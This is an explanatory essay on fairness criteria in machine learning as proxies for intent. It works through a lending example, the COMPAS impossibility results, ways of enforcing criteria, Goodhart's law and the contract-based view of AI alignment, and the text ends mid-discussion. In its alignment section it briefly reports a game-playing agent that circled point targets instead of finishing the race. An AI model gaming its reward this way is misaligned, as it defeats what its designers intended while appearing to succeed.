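# Fairness Criteria as Proxies for Intent, and What Happens When They Are Optimized

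## Fairness criteria, proxies and Goodhart's law

In machine learning, a fairness criterion is a statistical condition on the decisions that an institution makes about people with the help of a predictive model. One common criterion is that a bank should approve the same share of loan applicants in two ethnic groups. Researchers have proposed dozens of others, and engineers write them into models as constraints, so that the model must predict as well as it can while meeting the condition. This practice rests on the often unstated assumption that meeting the condition makes decisions fairer, or leaves the people it should protect better off. Critics dispute this assumption, and some of them regard the cases where it fails as examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If they are right, fairness constraints are a small and well-studied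 example of a general problem with machines that optimize, which is that the objective someone wrote down may differ from what they wanted.

### One lending decision

Consider a bank with 400 loan applicants, 200 in group A and 200 in group B. Group A is the protected group, the one that a fairness criterion should shield from unfair decisions. The bank is the decision-maker; an employer or a university could take its place. Nobody knows in advance who will repay, so the bank relies on a score, a number that summarizes an applicant's record and rises with the likelihood of repayment, and it lends to everyone above some threshold. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built their analysis on a set-up of this kind. With three score levels and invented numbers, the applicants might look like this:

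| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 36 | 90 | 81 |
| Middle | 70 | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| Low | 90 | 9 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 200 | 120 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, here repayment. It is 40% in group A and 60% in group B. A gap like this may reflect real differences in income, or only differences in record-keeping. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) gives the example of loan clerks who are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, which makes women appear to pay late more often.

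Suppose that a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 2. Lending at a given score is then profitable only if more than two-thirds of applicants with that score repay, so the bank lends only to high scorers. It makes 117 good loans and 13 bad ones, for a profit of 91. This is the unconstrained policy, which maximizes the decision-maker's utility without any fairness criterion. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, is 20% in group A and 45% in group B.

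### Four criteria

Here Ŷ = 1 means the bank grants the loan, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay it, S is the score, and G is the group.

Demographic parity holds when the selection rates are equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The unconstrained bank misses this by 25 percentage points. The cheapest way to close the gap is to also lend to 50 of the 70 middle scorers in group A, perhaps chosen by lot. Each of those loans loses half a unit on average, whereas turning away a high scorer in group B would forgo 0.7 units.

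Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and holds when the bank approves the same share of them in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

That share is the true positive rate. Without a constraint, it is 45% in group A (36 out of 80) and 67.5% in group B (81 out of 120). Lending to 36 of group A's middle scorers closes the gap.

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default:

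P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The share of would-be defaulters who get a loan is the false positive rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and a weaker criterion, equal opportunity. In the example, the bank can meet equalized odds by lending to 16 of A's middle scorers while refusing some of B's high scorers.

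Calibration concerns the score itself. A score is calibrated across groups when it means the same thing in each of them:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

The invented score is calibrated, since nine in ten high scorers repay in either group, as do half of the middle scorers and a tenth of the low scorers. Predictive parity, a closely related criterion, holds when the people whom the bank approves repay at equal rates across groups. A calibrated score can fail to meet it. If the bank lowered its threshold to include all the middle scorers, the score would remain as calibrated as before, but 65% of A's borrowers would repay, compared with 73% of B's.

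The next table sets out the loans under each policy. Where a cell holds two percentages, group A comes first.

| Policy | Loans to A (repaid + defaulted) | Loans to B (repaid + defaulted) | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of loans repaid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 36 + 4 | 81 + 9 | 20%, 45% | 45%, 68% | 3%, 11% | 90%, 90% | 91 |
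| Demographic parity | 61 + 29 | 81 + 9 | 45%, 45% | 76%, 68% | 24%, 11% | 68%, 90% | 66 |
| Equal opportunity | 54 + 22 | 81 + 9 | 38%, 45% | 68%, 68% | 18%, 11% | 71%, 90% | 73 |
| Equalized odds | 44 + 12 | 66 + 8 | 28%, 37% | 55%, 55% | 10%, 10% | 79%, 89% | 70 |

### Why the criteria conflict

No row of the table meets all the criteria, and no cleverer choice of loans would change that. The best-known demonstration came out of a quarrel over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The vendor, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, which is predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*,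 showed that the two findings belong together, by way of an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classification:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate and FPR is the false positive rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of would-be repayers whom the bank turns down, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved people who repay. The identity follows from counting. Out of N applicants, pN would repay, and the bank approves (1 − FNR)pN of them. For each approved repayer, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved defaulters. Dividing the number of approved defaulters by the (1 − p)N people who would default gives the false positive rate.

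If PPV is equal across groups but the base rates differ, the first factor differs, so FPR and FNR cannot both be equal. In the loan example, PPV is 90% for both groups under the unconstrained policy. If the bank could keep it there and also bring both true positive rates to 45%, group A's false positive rate would be 0.67 × 0.11 × 0.45, or 3.3%, and group B's would be 1.5 × 0.11 × 0.45, or 7.5%. In the COMPAS data, the recidivism rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. At those base rates, a tool with equal PPV and equal false negative rates would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, so ProPublica and Northpointe could both have calculated correctly.

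Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result for scores at about the same time. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a calibrated score must have different averages in the two groups for repayers, for defaulters, or for both. In the example, the average estimated chance of repayment among repayers is 64% in group A and 76% in group B.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a simpler reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, which means the bank approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers. According to Weerts and colleagues, the two criteria are incompatible when base rates differ and the predictions carry any information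 about the outcome. Demographic parity even rules out a perfect predictor, since a bank that approved all the repayers and nobody else would approve 40% of one group and 60% of the other.

Chouldechova's conflict disappears if prediction is perfect or if the groups have equal base rates, and rules can help equalize base rates if people change their behaviour in response to them. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, construct a scheme that first equalizes error rates, partly by randomizing, and then adjusts the stakes of a decision, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until both groups comply at the same rate. Error-rate balance and predictive parity then both hold. However, the same decision may have to carry a heavier penalty for one group than for the other, which can reintroduce inequality in the consequences.

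### How designers enforce a criterion

A designer can impose a fairness criterion as a hard constraint, so that the training algorithm maximizes accuracy or profit only among models that satisfy it. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) writes demographic parity as one equation per group, which sets the group's selection rate equal to the overall rate, and equalized odds as two per group. In practice designers often allow a tolerance. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) let each group's average prediction loss differ from the mean across groups by at most a chosen amount. They constrain the loss because the usual training methods need a slope to follow, and loss varies smoothly with the network's parameters, while selection rates move in jumps. So in deep learning,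 the constraint that is convenient to impose may already be a proxy for the fairness criterion.

With a fairness penalty, the algorithm minimizes its prediction error plus λ times the gap between groups, where the designer picks the weight λ. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version in which the gap is the difference between the two groups' average predictions. In the loan example, closing each percentage point of the selection gap costs the bank 1 unit. A penalty below 1 unit per point therefore changes nothing, and one slightly above it leads the bank all the way to demographic parity. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates a theorem by Menon and Williamson that, for the standard criteria, a constrained problem is equivalent to a penalized one for a suitable λ.

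A suitable λ is hard to find. Kliachkin and colleagues cite an argument by Cotter and others for using constraints instead: the right weights may depend on the dataset, and a weighted sum obscures the balance between accuracy and fairness, while a constraint makes the requirement on the model explicit. The two approaches can also produce very different results. On CelebA, a face-photograph dataset, *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* reports 91% accuracy for a network with a built-in layer that guarantees the constraint and 52% for the same network with a penalty, though this comparison comes from the layer's inventors.

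The remaining method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its decisions afterwards, usually with a separate threshold for each group. All the repairs in the loan example work this way. Hardt and colleagues showed how to compute the adjustment that loses the least accuracy. This adjustment needs only the score and the applicant's group when the decision is made. Fairlearn, a widely used software package, includes the method. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tests it in eight evaluations because it works with any classifier already in production. The method may have a legal drawback, since Liu and colleagues note that thresholds that depend on group membership can be challenged in court.

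### Proxy, specification and alignment

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of what they want. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that every metric is a proxy. They cite a case in which researchers used a model to find predictors of stroke in medical records, and accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest. The records contained billing codes rather than strokes themselves, and patients acquire billing codes by having access to care and using it, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who visit doctors. The main dispute is whether a fairness criterion is a proxy in this sense and, if so, for what. Weerts and colleagues add that a number that works well as a metric, for checking a model built without regard to it, can work badly once it becomes a constraint.

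Specification means stating what a system should achieve in a form that it can optimize. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, pairs it with validation, which means checking that the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. A bank could specify demographic parity correctly and satisfy it exactly, but still fail validation if demographic parity does not meet those needs.

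Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Definitions vary, and the Singapore document observes that current research mostly uses a modest one, making systems behave as intended. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, attribute the problem to the difference between the reward that designers specify and what the relevant people value. Their example is a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game with points as the reward, which learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. They compare such rewards to contracts, which also cannot cover every contingency, and conclude that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes misalignment both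 to proxy metrics that fail to capture the intended goal and to differences in what the human and the system know.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had moved with it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart concluded from this in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, through Keith Hoskin and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

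*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four variants. How much the effect matters depends on the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the process selects for good values of the proxy.

In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects on its errors. If an employer hires the top scorer among hundreds on an aptitude test, that person is able but was probably also lucky on the day. If ability and luck both follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate who scores 30 points above average has an expected ability only 15 points above average. This happens with every inexact measure, though the employer still does better than by hiring at random.

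In **extremal** Goodhart, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions may fail at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge can read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so anyone who relies on it because it works in everyday winds can underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

In the **causal** form of Goodhart's law, changing the proxy does not necessarily change the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' marks by falsifying them, without teaching the pupils anything.

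In the **adversarial** form of Goodhart's law, people with their own aims respond to the measure. According to a story of doubtful accuracy, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Institutions that must meet a fairness measure can similarly game it.

Optimizing a proxy is not always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) distinguish three outcomes of heavy optimization. In the benign case, the proxy loses its correlation with the goal, but the goal keeps rising. In the weak case, the goal stalls short of its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum. The outcome depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors and how those errors relate to the goal. They prove that the outcome is benign when the errors are bell-shaped and have a smaller spread than the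 goal. The outcome is strong in another of their models, where extreme errors are common and tend to accompany low values of the goal. A fairness criterion could therefore become less informative under optimization without hurting anyone, so evidence that it has become less informative does not establish harm.

### Four views of what a criterion is

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield class fairness and bias among the alignment problems and treat a fairness criterion as a proxy for its designer's intent. On a rival view, rooted in egalitarian political philosophy, institutions owe people equal treatment for its own sake, so a criterion may express the goal directly. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that anyone can state justice as an objective for an algorithm and accepts fairness metrics as diagnostics at best. Liu and colleagues would aim at long-term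 outcomes where a reliable model of them exists, because a constraint that equalizes today's decisions can leave the protected group worse off later.

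## The case for treating a fairness criterion as a proxy

An employer who wants to hire fairly tries to choose people for their ability, not their race or gender. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat fairness as an alignment problem because they read the technical work on it as an attempt to make algorithms do the same. The algorithm is given a formula in place of this complicated goal. On this view, a criterion such as demographic parity does not by itself determine what is fair, and designers should judge it by what happens to people once a machine optimizes under it.

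### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Suppose a grocer agrees to pay a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Neither of them means that the farmer must deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or that the grocer must pay for rotten peas, but the contract doesn't mention either case. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible state of the world. Economists and legal scholars have long held that people can rarely write one. Nobody thinks of everything, drafting costs money, and some of what matters is too hard to describe precisely or to prove in court. Sometimes the parties leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or to let a judge decide once more is known.

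Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that most of these reasons have counterparts in the design of reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour. Designers overlook situations, limit their effort, and want things that no known technique can turn into a reward. Adding a fairness constraint doesn't make the formula complete. If a bank adds demographic parity to its profit target, the formula covers approval rates but still omits whether borrowers can afford their loans.

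Contract theory also suggests why adding a term can make matters worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve the school better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should sometimes reward an easily measured outcome less strongly than they could, or leave it out. In lending, approval rates are easy to measure, but a loan's effect on someone's life is much harder to measure.

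Their other suggestion is to give the algorithm a more complete reward. For a hiring algorithm, the reward would reflect everything people care about when they judge who should get a job. The idea resembles selling a firm to its badly motivated manager, which sometimes works because the manager then bears the consequences of all his decisions. This is a direction for research rather than a method, so a designer who has to release a model next month will probably still use a fairness metric.

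### From diagnostic to constraint

The analogy with contracts gives a reason to expect a gap, but it does not explain what goes wrong when an algorithm optimizes under a fairness constraint. Weerts and colleagues make an argument about this.

The argument starts from a distribution of benefits and burdens that someone has moral reason to want. Under suitable moral and factual assumptions, a model that delivers this distribution will also satisfy a certain fairness metric, such as demographic parity. The metric is then a useful diagnostic, because if a model fails it, either the assumptions are wrong or the model is treating people unfairly, and someone should find out which.

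Satisfying demographic parity does not show that a model does what its designer intended. Many different models satisfy it, and some of them distribute benefits and burdens in ways that nobody wanted. This may matter little when the metric serves only as a check, because a model that was not optimized for the metric is less likely to have satisfied it in an unintended way. When the metric is a constraint, the training algorithm searches for the most accurate or profitable model that satisfies it. That search does not favour the models that the designer had in mind, so the algorithm achieves parity in whatever way sacrifices the least accuracy or profit. The same metric can therefore be justified as a diagnostic but unjustified as a constraint. In Weerts and colleagues' terms, anyone who designs a fairness-constrained algorithm must assume an exception to Goodhart's law.

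Hardt and colleagues had already made a similar complaint about demographic parity. A firm can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. This can happen without ill will when the firm has too little data on one group to tell who is qualified. They proposed replacing demographic parity with equalized odds or equal opportunity, and adjusting a finished model's decisions to meet the new criterion. Weerts and colleagues use this adjustment method as their test case and find that the problem recurs.

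### Lending

When a score gives an accurate probability of repayment, the best threshold depends only on the costs of the possible outcomes:

t* = (c(FP) − c(TN)) / (c(FP) − c(TN) + c(FN) − c(TP))

c(FP) is the cost of a false positive, here a loan that ends in default, and the other terms are the costs of true negatives, false negatives and true positives. With a loss of 2 on a default and a gain of 1 on a repaid loan, the formula gives the bank's existing threshold of two-thirds.

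To reach demographic parity, the bank lends to middle scorers in group A, half of whom repay. A threshold of one-half would be right for a lender that lost only 1 on a default, so the constraint has in effect halved the cost that the bank assigns to a default, but only for group A. Weerts and colleagues accept that different costs for different groups can be justified, for example where past injustice has left one group worse off. But the designer should then set the costs first and derive the thresholds from them. The adjustment method instead picks the thresholds that equalize the rates at the least loss, so the implied costs depend on how the scores happen to be distributed.

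This matters because a loan can harm the borrower. Weerts and colleagues assume that a loan benefits borrowers who repay and harms those who default. Under demographic parity, group A gets 50 extra loans, and 25 of them end in default. If a default does a borrower as much harm as a repaid loan does good, the group gains nothing on balance, and if it does more harm, the group loses. Liu and colleagues built a full model of this effect. Equal opportunity counts only people who would repay, but the bank satisfies it in the same way, with 36 loans to middle scorers, 18 of whom default.

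### Disease detection

In another of their examples, a model predicts who will get a deadly disease, and the people it flags receive a preventive treatment with severe side effects. The disease is equally common in both groups, but people in group A more often have no symptoms, so the model finds fewer of their cases.

Suppose each group has 1,000 members, 100 of whom will fall ill, and the model correctly flags 80 people in group B and 40 in group A, with no false alarms. Demographic parity would then require 40 more treatments in group A or 40 fewer in group B. An algorithm that minimizes total mistakes would add the treatments in group A. But no evidence distinguishes the 60 undetected cases there from the 900 healthy people, so the extra treatments would on average reach two or three people who need them and 37 or 38 who do not. The gap in treatment rates was a good diagnostic because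 it indicated that the model was missing cases, but enforcing parity closes the gap while still missing 57 or 58 of the 60 undetected cases.

Equalized odds fails in a different way, by harming one group without helping the other. Suppose the model catches 90% of cases in group B and only 60% in group A, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both. Moving a threshold trades one kind of mistake for another without making the model more informative about group A. If group A's results stay the same, equalizing the error rates requires making the model worse for group B. For a yes-or-no prediction, the adjustment method does this by randomly selecting for treatment about 66% of the people in group B whom the model flags and about 4% of those it doesn't. As a result, 30 of every 100 people in group B who will fall ill lose the treatment, with no benefit to group A.

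Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and they usually raise it against egalitarianism in general. Another problem is that the lottery can give two patients with identical records different treatment. When the model produces a graded score, Hardt and colleagues confine the lottery to people whose scores fall between two thresholds. Weerts and colleagues answer that this may not restrict it to borderline cases, because a model's scores can misstate how uncertain it is and nothing limits how far apart the thresholds are. In the extreme, everyone in a group could be subject to the lottery.

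Hardt and colleagues have a reply to the charge of levelling down. Under their criteria, a model that predicts poorly for one group leaves the decision-maker worse off, which gives it a reason to collect better data about that group. This argument is reasonable in lending, where the bank loses profit when its predictions are poor. It is weaker for disease detection, because patients in group B would suffer much of the harm until the better data arrived.

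The adjustment method can also work as intended. Suppose biased supervisors have marked all women down by about the same amount, and a firm trains its hiring model on their appraisals. Lowering the threshold for women by that amount undoes the bias. Making predictions worse for the advantaged group can even help the protected group when interviews are scarce, since each wrongly rejected applicant frees a place for someone else. So the outcome depends on how the inequality arose and who benefits from a decision, and the constraint contains no information about either. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are highly stylized and cover only short-term effects. They show that a constraint can defeat its own purpose, but not how often this happens in practice.

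### From fairer algorithms to AI safety

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, treat biased software and the hypothetical dangers of superhuman AI as parts of one subject. They classify facial-analysis programs that perform poorly for women and non-white people as cases of "social value misalignment". They also describe a cleaning robot whose designers check only for visible dirt because a full inspection takes too long. Shortcuts like this make a system more likely to drift from its purpose, and the problem grows when the system is too advanced for people to evaluate easily. They attribute the problem to a combination of autonomy, intelligence and powerful optimization. All of these come in degrees, so a credit model with a fairness constraint could be a mild case of a problem that gets worse as they increase.

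They also widen the idea of a target, because instructions, intentions and preferences can themselves be misinformed, irrational or unethical. A bank could get exactly the lending policy its directors intended and still treat applicants unjustly. The fault would then lie with the intention, and a more faithful proxy would not help.

*Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) applies the same diagnosis to privacy and transparency. The standard formal definition of privacy, differential privacy, limits how much one person's data can affect a published result, usually by adding random noise. According to figures the paper cites, its use for the 2020 US census lowered the counted population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34%, and such counts help determine federal funding. On fairness, the paper cites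 a survey in which people who understood demographic parity better tended to dislike it more. This is some evidence that the criterion differs from what people mean by fairness, although those people may have understood its purpose and disliked that too. More generally, the paper argues that a property may not be worth optimizing in every setting, even if it can always be computed.

### What the view predicts

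If a fairness criterion is a proxy, harm should grow with optimization pressure. Pressure rises when the designer narrows the permitted gap between groups, puts more weight on a fairness penalty, or uses a more flexible model with more ways to close the gap. Thomas and Uminsky expect AI to heighten the usual risks of metrics, because training a deep-learning model means making a measure the target, and computers optimize very efficiently. In the loan example, the bank must make two more loans to middle scorers for each percentage point it adds to group A's selection rate, and one of the two ends in default. After 70 such loans, no middle scorers are left, and nine in ten of the next borrowers default.

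However, even heavy optimization can be benign. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the outcome tends to worsen as extreme gaps between the proxy and the goal become more common relative to extreme values of the goal. The proxy view is thus compatible with a constraint that does good at every strength, so the prediction is hard to refute with a single case. The view would still be weakened if loose constraints typically did as much harm as tight ones, because that would suggest that the criterion was a bad idea from the start and that optimization had little to do with the harm.

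The view also implies that a measure closer to the intent should do better. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recounts a study by Obermeyer and others of a health-care algorithm that affected millions of patients. The algorithm used health-care costs as a proxy for illness, and it selected far fewer Black patients for additional care than a measure of their health needs would have. This fits the view only indirectly, because costs were what the algorithm predicted, not a fairness criterion imposed on it. A more direct test would compare how group A fares when the same lending system is constrained on approvals and when it is constrained on what later happens to borrowers.

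### When the intent is vague or disputed

A proxy can miss its target only if the target exists. The bank's directors, its regulator and its applicants would probably describe fair lending differently, and some of them would have no definite idea of it. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) class fairness among the concepts that can be "essentially contested", which means that people who understand the word still disagree about its proper use. They attribute the rancour over the COMPAS score partly to a lack of clarity about how people were assessing fairness. So a critic who says that demographic parity misses its target may only be expressing a preference for another conception of fairness.

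Defenders of the proxy view can answer that contracts face the same difficulty and still work. The grocer and the farmer may never have had any intention about hurricanes, yet a court can decide what their agreement requires. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows others would blame her for breaking it. If the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, she might knock the vase over, and few would object. Law and custom fill the gaps in the contract, so no one needs to have the full target in mind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to learn what a community would condemn.

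This answer is more convincing for vases than for fairness, where the community's norms are in dispute. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) point out in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* that even a rule against "harmful bias" leaves most of its meaning unspecified, because both words depend on context.

But a criterion can also miss every proposed target. People who disagree about what fair medicine requires could mostly agree that it does not require withholding treatment from 30 sick people when nobody benefits. Where the targets do differ, it still makes sense to ask whether the criterion serves each one. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* similarly treats alignment as always relative to someone, so a system can serve its developer well and fail the people it affects.

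Someone then has to choose among them, and Weerts and colleagues doubt that machine-learning engineers have the moral authority to do so. Gabriel and Ghazavi favour principles that people with different moral outlooks could all endorse. Stanczak and colleagues want the people affected to take part in setting the objective. They also warn against taking the contract analogy too literally, because it can suggest that two clearly defined parties have a deal that only needs finishing.

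These replies make the proxy view harder to test. If people can dispute the target, they can also dispute which measure comes closer to it, so the second prediction is testable only where they agree on the answer, as most would about illness and health-care costs. The replies also would not persuade someone who wants equality for its own sake. Weerts and colleagues allow that equalizing error rates in the disease example would make sense to such a person, for whom the criterion is not a proxy for anything else.

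## The case that equal treatment is owed in itself

If an employer interviews a man and turns away an equally qualified woman, she has a complaint, even if she soon finds a better job or women as a group end up no worse off. On the view that institutions owe people equal treatment for its own sake, a fairness criterion can express this kind of complaint in a form a computer can check. A later fall in the protected group's average welfare would not show that the criterion had failed, just as a foolish election result does not show that some voters should have been denied the vote.

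The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls a complaint comparative if it depends on how someone else fared. A non-comparative complaint is that a person got less than she was due, whatever happened to others. Most fairness criteria are comparative and rest on the principle of treating like cases alike. But both sides in the COMPAS dispute could invoke that principle. It could mean that defendants who behave alike should get similar scores, or that defendants with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend. Anyone choosing a criterion has to decide which similarities make two cases alike.

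### Where differences between groups come from

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) traces a difference between groups through four "spaces". Weerts and colleagues later added a fifth, for a decision's effect on the person concerned.

| Space | What it contains | Example in hiring | What can distort the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | Innate capacities | Talent for selling | Life's bias, such as poor schooling |
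| Construct | Abilities that people have developed | Skill at selling today | Measurement bias, such as supervisors who mark women down |
| Observed | Measurements of those abilities | Appraisals and CVs | Technical bias, such as a model that predicts less well for one group |
| Decision | The model's predictions | Who gets an interview | Unequal utility, since an interview is worth more to someone without a job |
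| Utility | Benefit or harm to the person | The value of the interview | |

The four-space version suggests that an institution should enforce demographic parity (which Hertweck and colleagues call statistical parity) if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has created a difference between them. The reason is that people are not responsible for an employer's faulty measurements or the circumstances of their birth, so neither should put them at a disadvantage.

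Whether a kind of life's bias is unjust depends on one's theory of justice. Luck egalitarians object to every inequality that people did not bring about by their own choices. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect native talent, as long as social class does not influence them and the worst-off benefit. Some philosophers hold that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and raises test scores there.

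Hertweck and colleagues give two counterexamples to the rule. In the first, pollution in poor neighbourhoods makes a severe congenital disorder more common in one group, which is unjust. A perfect test identifies the affected pregnancies, and a treatment prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines. Treating exactly those pregnancies violates demographic parity, but nobody has a claim against the doctors, because nobody would be better off under a different allocation. In the second, rescue drones save more people per flight in a crowded city than in its suburbs after a flood, so the group that mostly lives in the suburbs has a tenth of the other group's chance of rescue. No injustice put that group there, but everyone needs rescue equally. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that rescuers should use the drones to bring the two groups' chances somewhat closer together, even if this saves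 fewer people, though they admit that this case is less clear-cut.

Both arguments depend on what each person could claim, and the cause of the inequality does not determine that. Weerts and colleagues therefore ask how a decision benefits or harms someone, and whether that gives her a moral claim to receive the benefit or avoid the burden.

### A hiring case and a lending case

Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for 60 interviews, and that 40 in each group would do the job well. Biased supervisors have marked women down, so the firm's records list only 20 of the women as capable, against 40 of the men. A model that reproduces the records selects 20 women and 40 men. It appears to satisfy equal opportunity perfectly because it selects everyone recorded as capable, but it passes over half of the capable women. A criterion that relies on biased measurements cannot detect the bias. Demographic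 parity does not use them, and it would give each group 30 interviews.

This makes demographic parity the right demand if the groups really are equally capable and if an interview benefits whoever gets it. Weerts and colleagues meet the second condition by assuming that every applicant is qualified enough to gain from an interview. But if the records are accurate and women have fallen behind because fewer of them could afford unpaid internships, they have a claim to parity only if that disadvantage is unjust and the employer should make up for it.

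In the lending example, 40% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. Suppose this gap is real, perhaps because more people in group A are single parents with unpredictable expenses, an explanation that Hertweck and colleagues take from Reuben Binns. A loan does not benefit everyone, so only applicants who would repay have an obvious claim to one. Without a constraint, such an applicant has a 45% chance of getting a loan if she belongs to group A and a 67.5% chance if she belongs to group B, although she is equally reliable in either case. Equal opportunity removes this difference.

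Equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, is the right demand if the repayment records are accurate and the main harm lies in refusing good borrowers. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, recommend it under similar conditions, with cancer screening as their example. They list lending under demographic parity, which they recommend where historical data is probably prejudiced and there is no agreed ground truth. If default seriously harms borrowers, people who would default also have a claim to protection from bad loans. Equalized odds is then the better candidate, and Weerts and colleagues think it could be justified in lending if past injustice caused a group's higher default rate.

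So the choice of criterion depends on facts that the data alone cannot supply. Whatever the group's average welfare, a person's claim to equal treatment depends on whether the decision helps or hurts that person. Someone who thinks equal treatment is owed in itself must therefore consider how a loan affects the borrower.

### Who should judge the risk

Demographic parity led the bank to make 50 loans to middle scorers in group A, half of whom default. Suppose a regulator, worried about the group's average credit score, tells the bank to refuse all 50. One applicant could object that she knows the odds are even, wants the money to start a business, and has the right to take the risk. Refusing her because a loan might lower her score treats her as unable to judge that risk. A bank that refuses her to protect its own profits at least does not claim to know what is good for her.

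The average score is also only a proxy for harm. A borrower who defaults after paying for a training course may be better off overall despite a lower score. Of the 50 borrowers, 25 would have repaid, and the regulator's rule makes them give up a benefit to protect the other 25.

A related idea is that institutions have a duty to treat people as individuals. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to predictions. If an insurer prices a driver's policy from the accidents of people who resemble her instead of from her own record, she pays for what others did. Benjamin Eidelson takes the duty to mean seeing people as partly the product of their own past choices. Stronger reasons can override the duty. For example, an emergency doctor should use statistics about other patients if they improve the chance of saving this one.

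The autonomy argument is convincing when the applicant understands the odds. It is weaker when the lender knows them and she does not, though the lender could then tell her the default rate and let her decide. It is weaker still when a default would also hurt her children. The argument also does not establish that selection rates should be equal. If any informed applicant in either group could take the risk, the rates would depend on people's choices.

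### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) more directly challenges the idea that criteria express claims. Hedden describes a perfectly fair algorithm that lacks equal error rates and equal selection rates, and argues from this example that neither is necessary for fairness.

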